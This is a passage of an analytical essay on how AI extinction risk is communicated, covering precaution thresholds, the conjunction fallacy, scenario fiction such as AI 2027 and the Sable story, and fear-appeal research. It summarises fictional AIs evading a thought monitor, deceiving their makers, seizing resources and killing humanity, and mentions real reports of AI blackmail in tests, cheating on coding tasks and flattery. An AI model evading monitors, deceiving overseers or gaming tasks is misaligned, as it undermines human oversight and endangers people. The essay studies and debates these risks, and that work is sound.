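Five out of seven is a good result for a book with that title. But the results are worst among AI workers, who know the subject best, and elected officials, who could act on it. No member of Congress who had praised the book in private was willing to do so in public. Soares admits that the table in which he tried to record every attempt "devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out the overall rate. Outsiders also have to take his word for how typical the private dinners were, because he can't share all the details.

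People can also endorse a book without agreeing with it. The qualified endorsement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. In the text that Soares reproduces, Shanahan is sceptical that AI's current path leads to extinction, but he thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. This supports the claim that blunt speakers can get a hearing, which is weaker than the claim that they convince people.

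The larger problem is that nobody sent similar readers a milder book, so the praise can't show that bluntness caused the warm reception. One commenter on Soares's post thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that changed the conversation. That timing rules out DeepSeek as the cause, but not the general progress of AI, which had been obvious since ChatGPT.

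Another commenter had tried the milder strategy as an organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He had expected people who joined over copyright or jobs to start worrying about extinction too. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody took it up. He now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. This one campaign may have failed for other reasons, but it is evidence against the common assumption that nearer harms are always an easier way to draw people in.

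### Objections from people who share the worry

A commenter called Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but he objected to Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. He argued that listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or doesn't know how many people disagree, and will feel less free to ask why. Buck tries to signal which of his claims are harder to accept. He presents "AI is a huge deal" as much easier to believe than the idea that an AI might want to seize people's resources.

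Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He was thinking of colleagues who argue about whether the risk is 25% or 90% and then sound hopelessly unsure in front of an official, although they all agree that it is reckless to build superintelligence with so little understanding of it. He wants them to start with what they agree on. That is reasonable advice for people who do agree, but it doesn't help much if the speaker's opinion is complicated. One commenter, who writes from what he calls "the 25% perspective", can't honestly say that the race is ridiculous and should stop, because he thinks a badly designed stop could make things worse. He compares it to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without settling what would replace it.

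Another commenter worried that stark warnings would sound like the familiar plea to pay attention to a tiny chance because the consequences would be enormous. People hear such pleas about all sorts of things and have learned to ignore them. Soares agreed that the plea does damage, and blamed it on people who think the danger is large but are afraid to say so. He went too far in adding that hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the chance is really small. Other commenters replied that they knew of informed sceptics who put the chance at about 1% or less. Those sceptics could make the plea honestly, so it matters whether it is also a good argument.

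### Big bang, low bar

*Big bang, low bar* (2024), by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, states a rule that safety engineers take for granted: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, who had already criticised the editors of *Nature* for their 2023 editorial, wants the title to become a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

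He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because punishing the innocent is worse. In both cases, how much evidence people should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Price gives the rule in words, but the threshold is easy to derive. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The precaution is worth its cost when

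*p* × *L* > *C*, and therefore when *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a precaution costs $80 billion. If the disaster is an accident that would do $800 billion of damage, the precaution is worth buying only if the chance of disaster is above 80/800, or 10%. If the disaster is extinction, counting only the lives of the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, and not future generations, puts the loss at $80 quadrillion. The threshold then falls to one in a million. Someone who puts the chance of each disaster at one in a thousand should therefore pay for the precaution only if the disaster is extinction.

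Real precautions remove only part of the risk. If this one removed only a hundredth of it, the threshold for extinction would rise to one in 10,000. Precautions can also cost much more. If halting AI development meant giving up $80 trillion in benefits and removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be back at 10%. So the rule doesn't show that any particular policy is right, even for someone who is very worried. It most strongly supports cheap measures such as research and inspections, which is close to what Price means by taking a risk seriously.

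Price uses commercial aviation to estimate how much risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million goes badly wrong. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit, so anyone who wants to dismiss such a risk needs to be extremely sure. He complains that Nature's editors dismissed the danger from AI without anything like the expertise needed to be that sure, though he doesn't claim to know that AI is dangerous.

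### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, whereas the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had evidence about its seals. He replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers usually have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgments. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because doing nothing is also a choice and could be the wrong one.

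The second objection is known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises that, if you refuse, he will use magic powers to torture a trillion people. You think he is almost certainly lying. But whatever tiny probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to push *p* × *L* above the value of your wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could block any project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. The argument from infinite losses that Richards and colleagues attacked has the same weakness, and the mugging shows that finite losses can produce it too.

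Price accepts that this is a reasonable point. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which would exclude the mugger, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The second answer makes the slogan less important than Price suggests, because people can see that a 10% chance of extinction matters without setting a specially low threshold for concern. It matters most to someone who thinks the chance is perhaps one in a thousand and would otherwise dismiss that as negligible. The first answer still requires people to decide which experts to trust, and Price concedes that there are major figures on both sides.

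The calculation does not support graphic description, because *L* is the same whether a writer describes eight billion deaths in a footnote or in a horror story. But Price's rule requires people to have a realistic idea of *L*, and experts' vocabulary can make that harder.

### Clean bombs

In the summer of 1984 the American scholar Carol Cohn attended a workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year among "defense intellectuals", the civilian experts who worked out how the United States should deter or fight a nuclear war. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) reports that they were charming, humorous and decent, and that they discussed nuclear war without any sign of horror. She attributes this lack of horror partly to their language.

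A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, so the word "clean" ignored the people killed by the blast. Analysts called incinerating cities "countervalue attacks" and human deaths "collateral damage". A "surgically clean" strike was a nuclear attack on the enemy's weapons and command centres. One official American estimate put the immediate deaths from such an attack at 2 to 20 million, another put the total at 18.3 million, and a third gave 50 million.

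The analysts could therefore look up the numbers, but their vocabulary let them talk for hours without thinking about what the numbers stood for.

*The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) recounts how Cohn learned the jargon, found it fun and discovered that the experts now listened to her. Then she realised that she had begun to think of nuclear war as distant from human lives. Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, has likewise caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the terminology, although recoiling is probably the most normal response.

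Larkin and Cohn are both describing their own experience, and neither shows that the language changed any decision. Larkin lists as an open question whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. She also thinks that people who work on the subject every day need some emotional distance to do the work at all. Cohn's evidence better supports the modest claim that technical language can stop its users from picturing what they are discussing.

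A commenter on Soares's post had noticed something similar in discussions of AI 2027, a scenario written by a group of forecasters. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon and hunts down the survivors with drones. The commenter complained that when the scenario's authors talk about that ending, they say AI "could move against humans" or might "end up taking over". A listener could easily take either phrase to mean a change of government.

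### Reticence among climate scientists

Cohn's experts used words that hid deaths. Some climate scientists think their colleagues have given estimates that are too low, or have kept their real opinions to themselves. James Hansen, then a climate modeller at NASA, noticed the problem while testifying in a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California. He had said the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked which glaciologists agreed with him in public, and demanded, "Name one!" Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, admits that he couldn't, although glaciologists had seemed deeply worried in conversation and by email.

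Hansen thinks that science rewards understatement. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer suggested that global warming could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen saw that scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist seemed more authoritative, although it wasn't clear who was right, and he believed that scientists who played down the danger got research money more easily. He also recalls a 1989 conference where scientists seemed united against him. One participant told a reporter that most of them would have said in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. Another was bothered that Hansen was "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

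Coxon makes much the same accusation about AI companies. But Hansen's own forecast shows the risk of overcorrecting. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. It left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because it thought too little was known to estimate this. As an illustration, Hansen supposed that melting ice sheets would add one centimetre in the decade to 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, that adds up to 511 centimetres. He conceded that he couldn't prove the doubling time but was confident that his figure was far better than an estimate without any acceleration.

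BioEd Online reported at the time that other scientists were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with scientific caution. Researchers commenting on RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, thought it reasonable to consider very fast rises in sea level, but objected to presenting such a hypothesis as a supported theory before anyone had tested it properly.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for a wider pattern by comparing IPCC projections with what had happened since. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3. Arctic summer ice had shrunk well below the panel's worst case. None of the panel's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as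 the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to the norms of science, by which researchers learn to be restrained and unemotional and to demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one.

Their interviews with scientists may be their most useful evidence for the dispute about AI. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports, because scientists were afraid of crying wolf. They had reason to be. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, but a warm late winter prevented it and newspapers attacked the agency for causing panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't put out another press release until it had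 "a complete story to tell".

Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is far from uniform. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming and a greater rise in sea level than occurred. The panel's later temperature projections were about right, and its statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of a group of experts who reviewed the question afterwards. There are few cases, and the analyses behind them share some data. Leaving out a process that nobody can yet model also isn't quite the same as predicting that it won't happen, though readers who see only the final range may not notice the difference.

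In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 63 to 101 centimetres if emissions are very high, and said that it couldn't rule out a rise of almost two metres. By that estimate, the top of the 2007 range was too low, as Hansen had said, but his illustration of five metres looks too high by a much larger margin.

### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

Brysse and colleagues could compare forecasts of sea level rise with measurements to see which forecasts were wrong and in which direction. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, so the record of climate forecasts gives no direct reason to raise or lower anyone's estimate for AI.

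The same causes might still apply to AI. AI researchers learn many of the same habits as climate scientists, and they have heard people compare their worries to religion and science fiction, so some of them probably hold back. But the incentives differ. In Hansen's account, the scientist who sounded the alarm lost money and standing. Companies that warn about AI have raised enormous sums, and if Serazio is right, the warnings help sell the product. An employee who goes public may reach millions of people but lose a career. These pressures work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

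An anonymous survey of AI staff could test whether people in the field say less than they think. It would be the kind of secret ballot that the scientists at Hansen's conference imagined. If staff expressed much more worry in the survey than they do in public, Coxon would be right about his former colleagues' reticence.

Until someone does that, it is risky to assume that a calm expert is hiding something. A reader who treats restraint as a sign of concealed fear will find every reassuring statement alarming, including sincere and correct ones. It is safer to look for evidence about the particular speaker, such as a private remark that contradicts the public one.

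## Do detailed scenarios make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is?

People who write scenarios about AI often leave out the odds or state them elsewhere, so readers have to guess how likely the events are. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the 1970s and found that added detail often raises them, even when the detail logically makes the events less likely.

### The conjunction fallacy

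The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either event. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. People who judge the combination more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983.

Some of their evidence came from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They tested 115 participants, most of whom were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion plus a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason whatever, but the forecasters gave it more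 than three times the probability. Two similar questions went the same way:

| Event | Who judged it | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet relations suspended (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: steep price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

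People who hear only about a suspension have to think of a reason for it themselves, and may not find one. Mentioning the invasion gives people a reason. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people then judge how likely the effect would be given the cause, and don't lower their estimate enough to account for the chance that the cause never happens.

Yudkowsky drew a lesson from this experiment in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, long before he co-wrote a book with a story in it. He points out that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody can have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". He then invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

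Adding a cause tripled the forecasters' estimate but left it well below 1%, so the experiment doesn't show that a good story can make experts expect a catastrophe.

The error also shrinks when people estimate one of the parts first or think in counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. That fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when students were asked for a number of men out of 100. Some psychologists think part of the improvement comes from clearer wording, because "probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary speech. An author who worries about misleading readers could ask them how many of 100 possible futures would match the story.

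### Events that are easy to imagine

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

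Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect can reverse. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

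Human extinction, like the inflamed liver, is probably hard for most people to picture, and they may take that difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. A good scenario makes extinction easier to picture, but it can then lead people to overestimate the likelihood. How easily someone can picture a disaster depends partly on who has written about it, which has no bearing on whether it will occur.

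### One story and many routes

Suppose a story about AI has eight steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If each step is only two-thirds likely, the total drops to about 4%. Readers who judge the story by how reasonable each step feels will greatly overestimate its probability.

Suppose there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 4%. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.96⁵, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. A critic could correctly call each route very unlikely and still badly underestimate the overall danger. The same person can therefore overrate one detailed story and underrate the whole class of outcomes it belongs to.

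Both calculations depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of exactly that story, but an AI whose plan failed at step five might find a substitute for that step. The other calculation treats the routes as independent, but most of them require an AI whose aims conflict with people's. If there is a 10% chance of such an AI, and each route then has a 40% chance of working, each route still has a 4% chance overall. But the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 9%, instead of the 18% it would be if the routes were independent.

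Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994 for why people underrate the class. According to their support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

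"AI causes a catastrophe" covers the same events as "AI causes a catastrophe through an engineered virus, a cyberattack, a war or in some other way". But the longer description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, so they usually give it a higher probability.

Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death. The students put unnatural causes at 32% on average. When they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, their answers added up to 53%. The true figure was about 8%. Listing the ways something could happen can therefore raise an estimate that is already too high. It can also lower an estimate if the examples are weak. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from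 disease.

### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots*, a film of less than eight minutes released in November 2017, shows a chief executive presenting a tiny drone that can recognise faces and carries an explosive charge. The drone kills a mannequin on stage. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* describes a scene in which a bomber drops $25 million worth of the drones, "enough to kill half a city", and the executive adds, "The bad half." Swarms later hunt down lawmakers and political activists. According to *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones*, the makers wanted to draw attention to weapons that select and attack human targets without human guidance.

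The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, paid for it. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had been failing to explain the danger in words. A very senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons wouldn't take over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. But Russell was worried that a few people could kill as many others as they had drones for, because weapons that need no pilot can be launched in any quantity.

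Russell appears at the end of the film to say that this future is still preventable. In the interview, he said that the drones on screen were computer-generated and that building real ones would take serious engineering but no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a wartime crash project could do it in under two years. When Crowder asked whether the drones were really as unstoppable as the executive claims, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. One of the film's most disputed claims therefore comes from a fictional salesman, and viewers get no hint of how far to believe him.

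Lee warned of panic and distress in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* The most detailed criticism came from Paul Scharre, who had helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He published it in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. In the opening, which CNAS reproduced in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he says the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He thought the film's slick production helped hide leaps of logic.

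Scharre agreed that the technology existed but judged four other assumptions questionable at best. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes those assumptions. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the magazine that had published Scharre's objections, and a blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes long passages of their reply.

| Assumption that Scharre attacked | Reply from Russell and his co-authors |
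|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Factories already mass-produce the Switchblade, a small drone for killing people, and its owners could turn it on civilians. The US military has flown 103 unarmed Perdix drones as a swarm. |
| There is no effective defence | Nobody should count on cheap defences for whole cities. At the end of the Blitz, after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. |
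| Governments can't keep such weapons from terrorists | Mass-produced drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles. The Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions on a black market. |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Without autonomy they can't. With it, they no longer need thousands of trained people. |

Scharre had written that the American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. He also thought a ban was futile, because anyone could turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon. Russell and his co-authors answered that the history of arms control contradicts this. As an example, Russell had told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty against the weapons has kept countries from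 mass-producing them. He also argued that terrorists with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, and that only an attacker with tens of thousands needs autonomy. If so, homemade drones are a much smaller problem than the one a ban is supposed to prevent.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Scharre attacked a story that requires four conditions to hold, and if each has an even chance given the earlier ones, the story's probability is about 6%. Russell and his co-authors defended the broader claim that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, which might be true even if nothing in the film ever happened. Their reply about terrorists is weak because it assumes the drones would be for sale on the black market, which Scharre had denied. They also conceded that the Switchblade still needed a radio link to its operator, although the Pentagon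 was working on drones that would need only intermittent contact.

In June 2021 Russell and three co-authors went further in an article titled "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" (listed in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). The war in Ukraine has since given each side some support. Governments now make small attack drones in enormous numbers, as Russell expected, though human pilots still steer most of them. Soldiers hang nets over roads to catch the drones, much as Scharre suggested, but the nets stop only some.

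### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative of the next few years. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. In 2027 the staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it races on, and a few years later the AI wipes out humanity with the bioweapon and drones already mentioned.

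AI 2027, which the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, has read, called its scenario a best guess, warned that it became much more uncertain after 2026, and said that the happier ending wasn't a recommendation. Its authors also explained that 2027 was about the most likely single year for the key events, but that their median estimates were later, so they thought the events would more likely than not happen after 2027. People who remember only the title will probably think that the authors expected everything to happen in 2027.

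Critics mostly objected to how quickly AI advances in AI 2027. They doubted that automating coding would speed up research as much as the scenario assumes, since experiments also need time and chips, and they found faults in the statistical model behind its dates. Its authors corrected errors, revised the model and, by the end of 2025, had moved their dates later. These changes matter a great deal to someone deciding what to do by 2027, but they are little help in judging whether the second ending could happen in 2035.

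AI 2027 defends its level of detail better than it defends its dates. It compares the exercise to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Planners don't expect the war to follow the script, but filling in every step helps them find problems they would otherwise miss. The detail is also meant to let people check later who was right. Each added detail makes the scenario as a whole less likely to come true, but it also gives critics another prediction to test.

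### The story of Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers use a new technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on many chips. They have forbidden it to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts, but Sable starts to think in terms the monitor doesn't recognise. It plants its own aims in the weaker version that the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal money and computing power and recruit helpers, including people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a light cold and causes several cancers a month later. People desperate for cures give it vast amounts of computing power. Once Sable has robots to maintain its machines, it no longer needs people, and humanity dies, perhaps because waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

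Soares and Yudkowsky present the story of Sable as one example and say that nobody can know how events would really go. One reviewer, who had worked on *AI 2027* and recommended the book, still disliked the story. He knew of no existing equivalent of the technique that transforms Sable, and suspected it was there to produce the sudden jump in ability that Soares and Yudkowsky expect but other people worried about AI don't. He argued that if they think such a jump is likely, they should have spent more time defending it, because it is the main point of disagreement. He also complained that every dramatic twist gives readers another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy.

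He may be right about the twists. The conjunction experiments suggest that readers would find Sable too believable, but Sherman's experiment with students and Sloman's with a list of diseases suggest that a far-fetched example can make a danger seem smaller. Only testing the story on readers would show which effect is larger.

The book's general answer to criticism of the story is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but everyone knows that the ice will melt.

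### "How exactly?"

Other critics find the warnings too vague. Readers of the online forum LessWrong have complained that they can't get a clear answer when they ask how a catastrophe would happen, as Derbyshire asked Hinton. When someone suggests that an AI could kill everyone with microscopic robots and a sceptic explains why that wouldn't work, the sceptic is told that the warning doesn't depend on that particular method.

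The usual justification for leaving out the details is an analogy with chess. An amateur playing Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict any of his moves. An amateur who could predict them all would be as good as Carlsen. On this view, asking how a superintelligence would win is a mistake, because it would use methods that people, being less intelligent, haven't thought of.

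That is a sound reply to anyone who argues that the danger must be small because each proposed method has a flaw, since the probability of losing also includes methods nobody has proposed. But people are confident that Carlsen will win because they know a lot about the game. He has beaten thousands of strong players, he starts with the same pieces as his opponent, and he is certainly trying to win. People dispute whether an AI would be trying to defeat anyone, and the chess comparison is no evidence either way.

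The chess argument also depends on both sides starting equal. If Carlsen gave up his queen and both rooks before the first move, a decent club player would expect to beat him. Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish an AI's capability from its power over the physical world. Richards and colleagues made much the same point about AI's dependence on people, and a large part of the Sable story is about how an AI might overcome that dependence. So the chess argument needs some account of how an AI would turn intelligence into power, although it doesn't need the exact steps.

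Vague warnings are also less useful. The LessWrong post that raised the complaint noted that scenarios repeatedly involve engineered diseases, missiles and starvation, and that people could work on defences against all three. Some of the people who worry most stay vague for a different reason. They don't want to give anyone ideas, or to put a plan into text that companies will use to train future AI systems. That is reasonable, but it leaves the audience with only the speaker's reputation to evaluate.

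### Stories that nobody can test

If an AI could win in ways nobody can foresee, it is hard to say what evidence would count against Soares and Yudkowsky's theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

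Barnett and his co-authors object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The chapter on why AI would acquire strange motives contains an invented conversation of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary chatbot named Mink. They found almost no research on real systems in the chapter. The book's online material does list cases of real AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. They reply that people do all these things, so the cases fit human-like motives better than alien ones.

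Most users find their chatbots friendly. Soares and Yudkowsky say this proves little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would have us suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of poisoning them. They argue that a theory that can explain both good and bad behaviour makes no predictions about today's systems. They also think the theory's defenders didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them behave well.

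The comparison with the colleague is unfair in one way, because nobody has repeatedly trained the colleague to bring cookies. But the complaint about predictions is a good one, and it matters most for people who say doom is nearly certain. Someone who puts the chance at 10% is already allowing for the theory to be wrong.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Barnett and colleagues, defended the use of logical arguments. The commenter said that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today isn't reassuring, and that when researchers do provoke such behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as a toy example. Another commenter thought the dispute over alien motives was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

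Barnett had made the charge before, and a defender answered with a story about a dog and a fire. One person says the fire will grow and kill the dog. Another agrees that it will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive. They expect to see the same things until the last moment, so neither can refute the other before then, and it would be odd to call only one of them unscientific. The first person has already predicted better than a third who expected the fire to die down. Critics of this reply pointed out that a theory which permits every observation is still worse than one which rules some out. They were right, but this applies to reassuring theories too, so a person who calls extinction extremely unlikely should also be able to say what would change their mind.

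Barnett and his co-authors do make a prediction from their own theory that could prove false. They expect AI to pass slowly through a middle stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare AI at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. They think people would notice and correct problems during this stage, as engineers did with cars and planes. Soares and Yudkowsky think the decisive attempt has to work the first time, because a superintelligence that turned hostile would leave no one to learn from the mistake.

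The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, fits parts of both accounts. OpenAI's agents did something harmful that the company hadn't intended, and people discovered it and responded. The evidence would more clearly support Barnett and his co-authors if such incidents became rarer as AI became more capable, and would count against them if incidents became more frequent or harder to detect. In the Sable story, the middle stage ends almost as soon as the new technique starts working, so readers absorbed in the plot accept the most disputed assumption without seeing an argument for it.

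## What does research show about fear and vividness in general?

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, and vivid ones for decades, mostly about topics such as smoking, cancer screening and dental hygiene. Fear and vividness are separate variables. Hubinger's reply to Coxon frightened people without giving any details, and an advertisement for chocolate cake can be vivid without being frightening. Experiments don't always separate the two, because the frightening version of a message often also has more detail or a nastier photograph.

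Most of this research also measures whether a message persuades people, not whether it leaves them with an accurate idea of the risk. Researchers record whether people come to approve of, plan or do what the message recommends, but people can do all of these while badly misjudging the risk.

### Fear and the way out

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade its audience by describing a threat to them. The best-known theory of when such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether an available action would reduce the threat and whether they could take it.

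Suppose the residents of the town below the dam get a leaflet about the flood. Those who think moving to higher ground would save them, and who can afford to move, start looking at houses. Witte calls this danger control. Others are just as frightened but think they can't escape, so they try to get rid of the fear by throwing the leaflet away, deciding that engineers always exaggerate, or getting angry with whoever wrote it. Witte calls this fear control, which includes denial. On this theory, a more frightening leaflet should help when efficacy is high and backfire when it is low.

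Several teams have tested the theory with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, used much looser criteria and so had far more material, from 127 articles. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished messages that a remedy works from messages that the audience can carry it out.

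The results are reported as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal will score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

| Meta-analysis | Material | Outcome | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
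| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | Behaviour | 0.31 for threat when efficacy was high, no effect when it was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 overall; 0.43 with a statement about efficacy, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | 0.31 overall; 0.35 if the message said the remedy works, 0.18 if it didn't mention this |

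All of these studies found that fear works better when the message also offers a remedy, but they disagree about fear on its own. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired, and messages that didn't mention efficacy still had about half the effect of those that did. This contradicts the prediction that such messages do harm. Peters and colleagues found that threat made no difference to behaviour unless efficacy was high, and they advise campaigners to use threat only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

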